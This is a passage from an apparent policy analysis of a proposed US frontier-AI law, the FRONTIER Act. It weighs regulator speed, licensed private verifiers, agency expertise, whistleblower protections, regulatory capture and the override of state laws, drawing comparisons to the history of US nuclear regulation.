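Any regulator that must approve models could be too slow. If reviews took as long as some of the NRC's have, a frontier model could be obsolete before it was approved. Belfield replies that only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator would have few applications and could start work during the months of training. His 2024 argument leaves out the changes companies make after training. Fast approval seems possible for a few of the most capable models, but not for every update.

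To address slowness, Fathom proposes licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods, so that Congress doesn't fix one test in law. That should keep the testing more current, but it wouldn't speed up the government's decision once a verifier finds a problem.

Hawley has also proposed a way to discourage recklessness without a regulator. In October he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions with an AI agent that they know, or should know, can hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The threat of lawsuits and prosecution would give developers a reason to be careful without delaying any release. But a court can act only after the damage is done, and the company might not be able to pay for it. Congress faced the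 same problem in 1957 with possible reactor accidents.

Expertise is a harder problem because a new commission would compete for researchers with the companies it regulated. The Joint Committee's staff had a similar concern about a separate nuclear regulator in the 1950s. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary consult expert panels and let verifiers hire specialists. Those measures would help, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to tell a good assessment from a bad one.

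Company employees could supply some of the missing knowledge. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act dropped those protections. The bill would still let anyone confidentially report a serious incident to the Under Secretary, but it would not protect the jobs of employees who did.

Hawley worries most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. At a September hearing, he said of AI companies, "No to them writing the regulations," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His objection applies to Anthropic's draft, though Congress can use a company's ideas without letting it write the law.

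The private verifiers are more exposed to capture, because each developer would choose its own and could reward a lenient one with more work. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the verifiers and collect their fees from developers.

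State laws are another protection against a weak federal regulator. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including laws in California, New York and Illinois. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace it. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

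Her version would cost companies more, but it fits the nuclear record better, since states were among the first outside regulators to control pollution at DOE's weapons plants.
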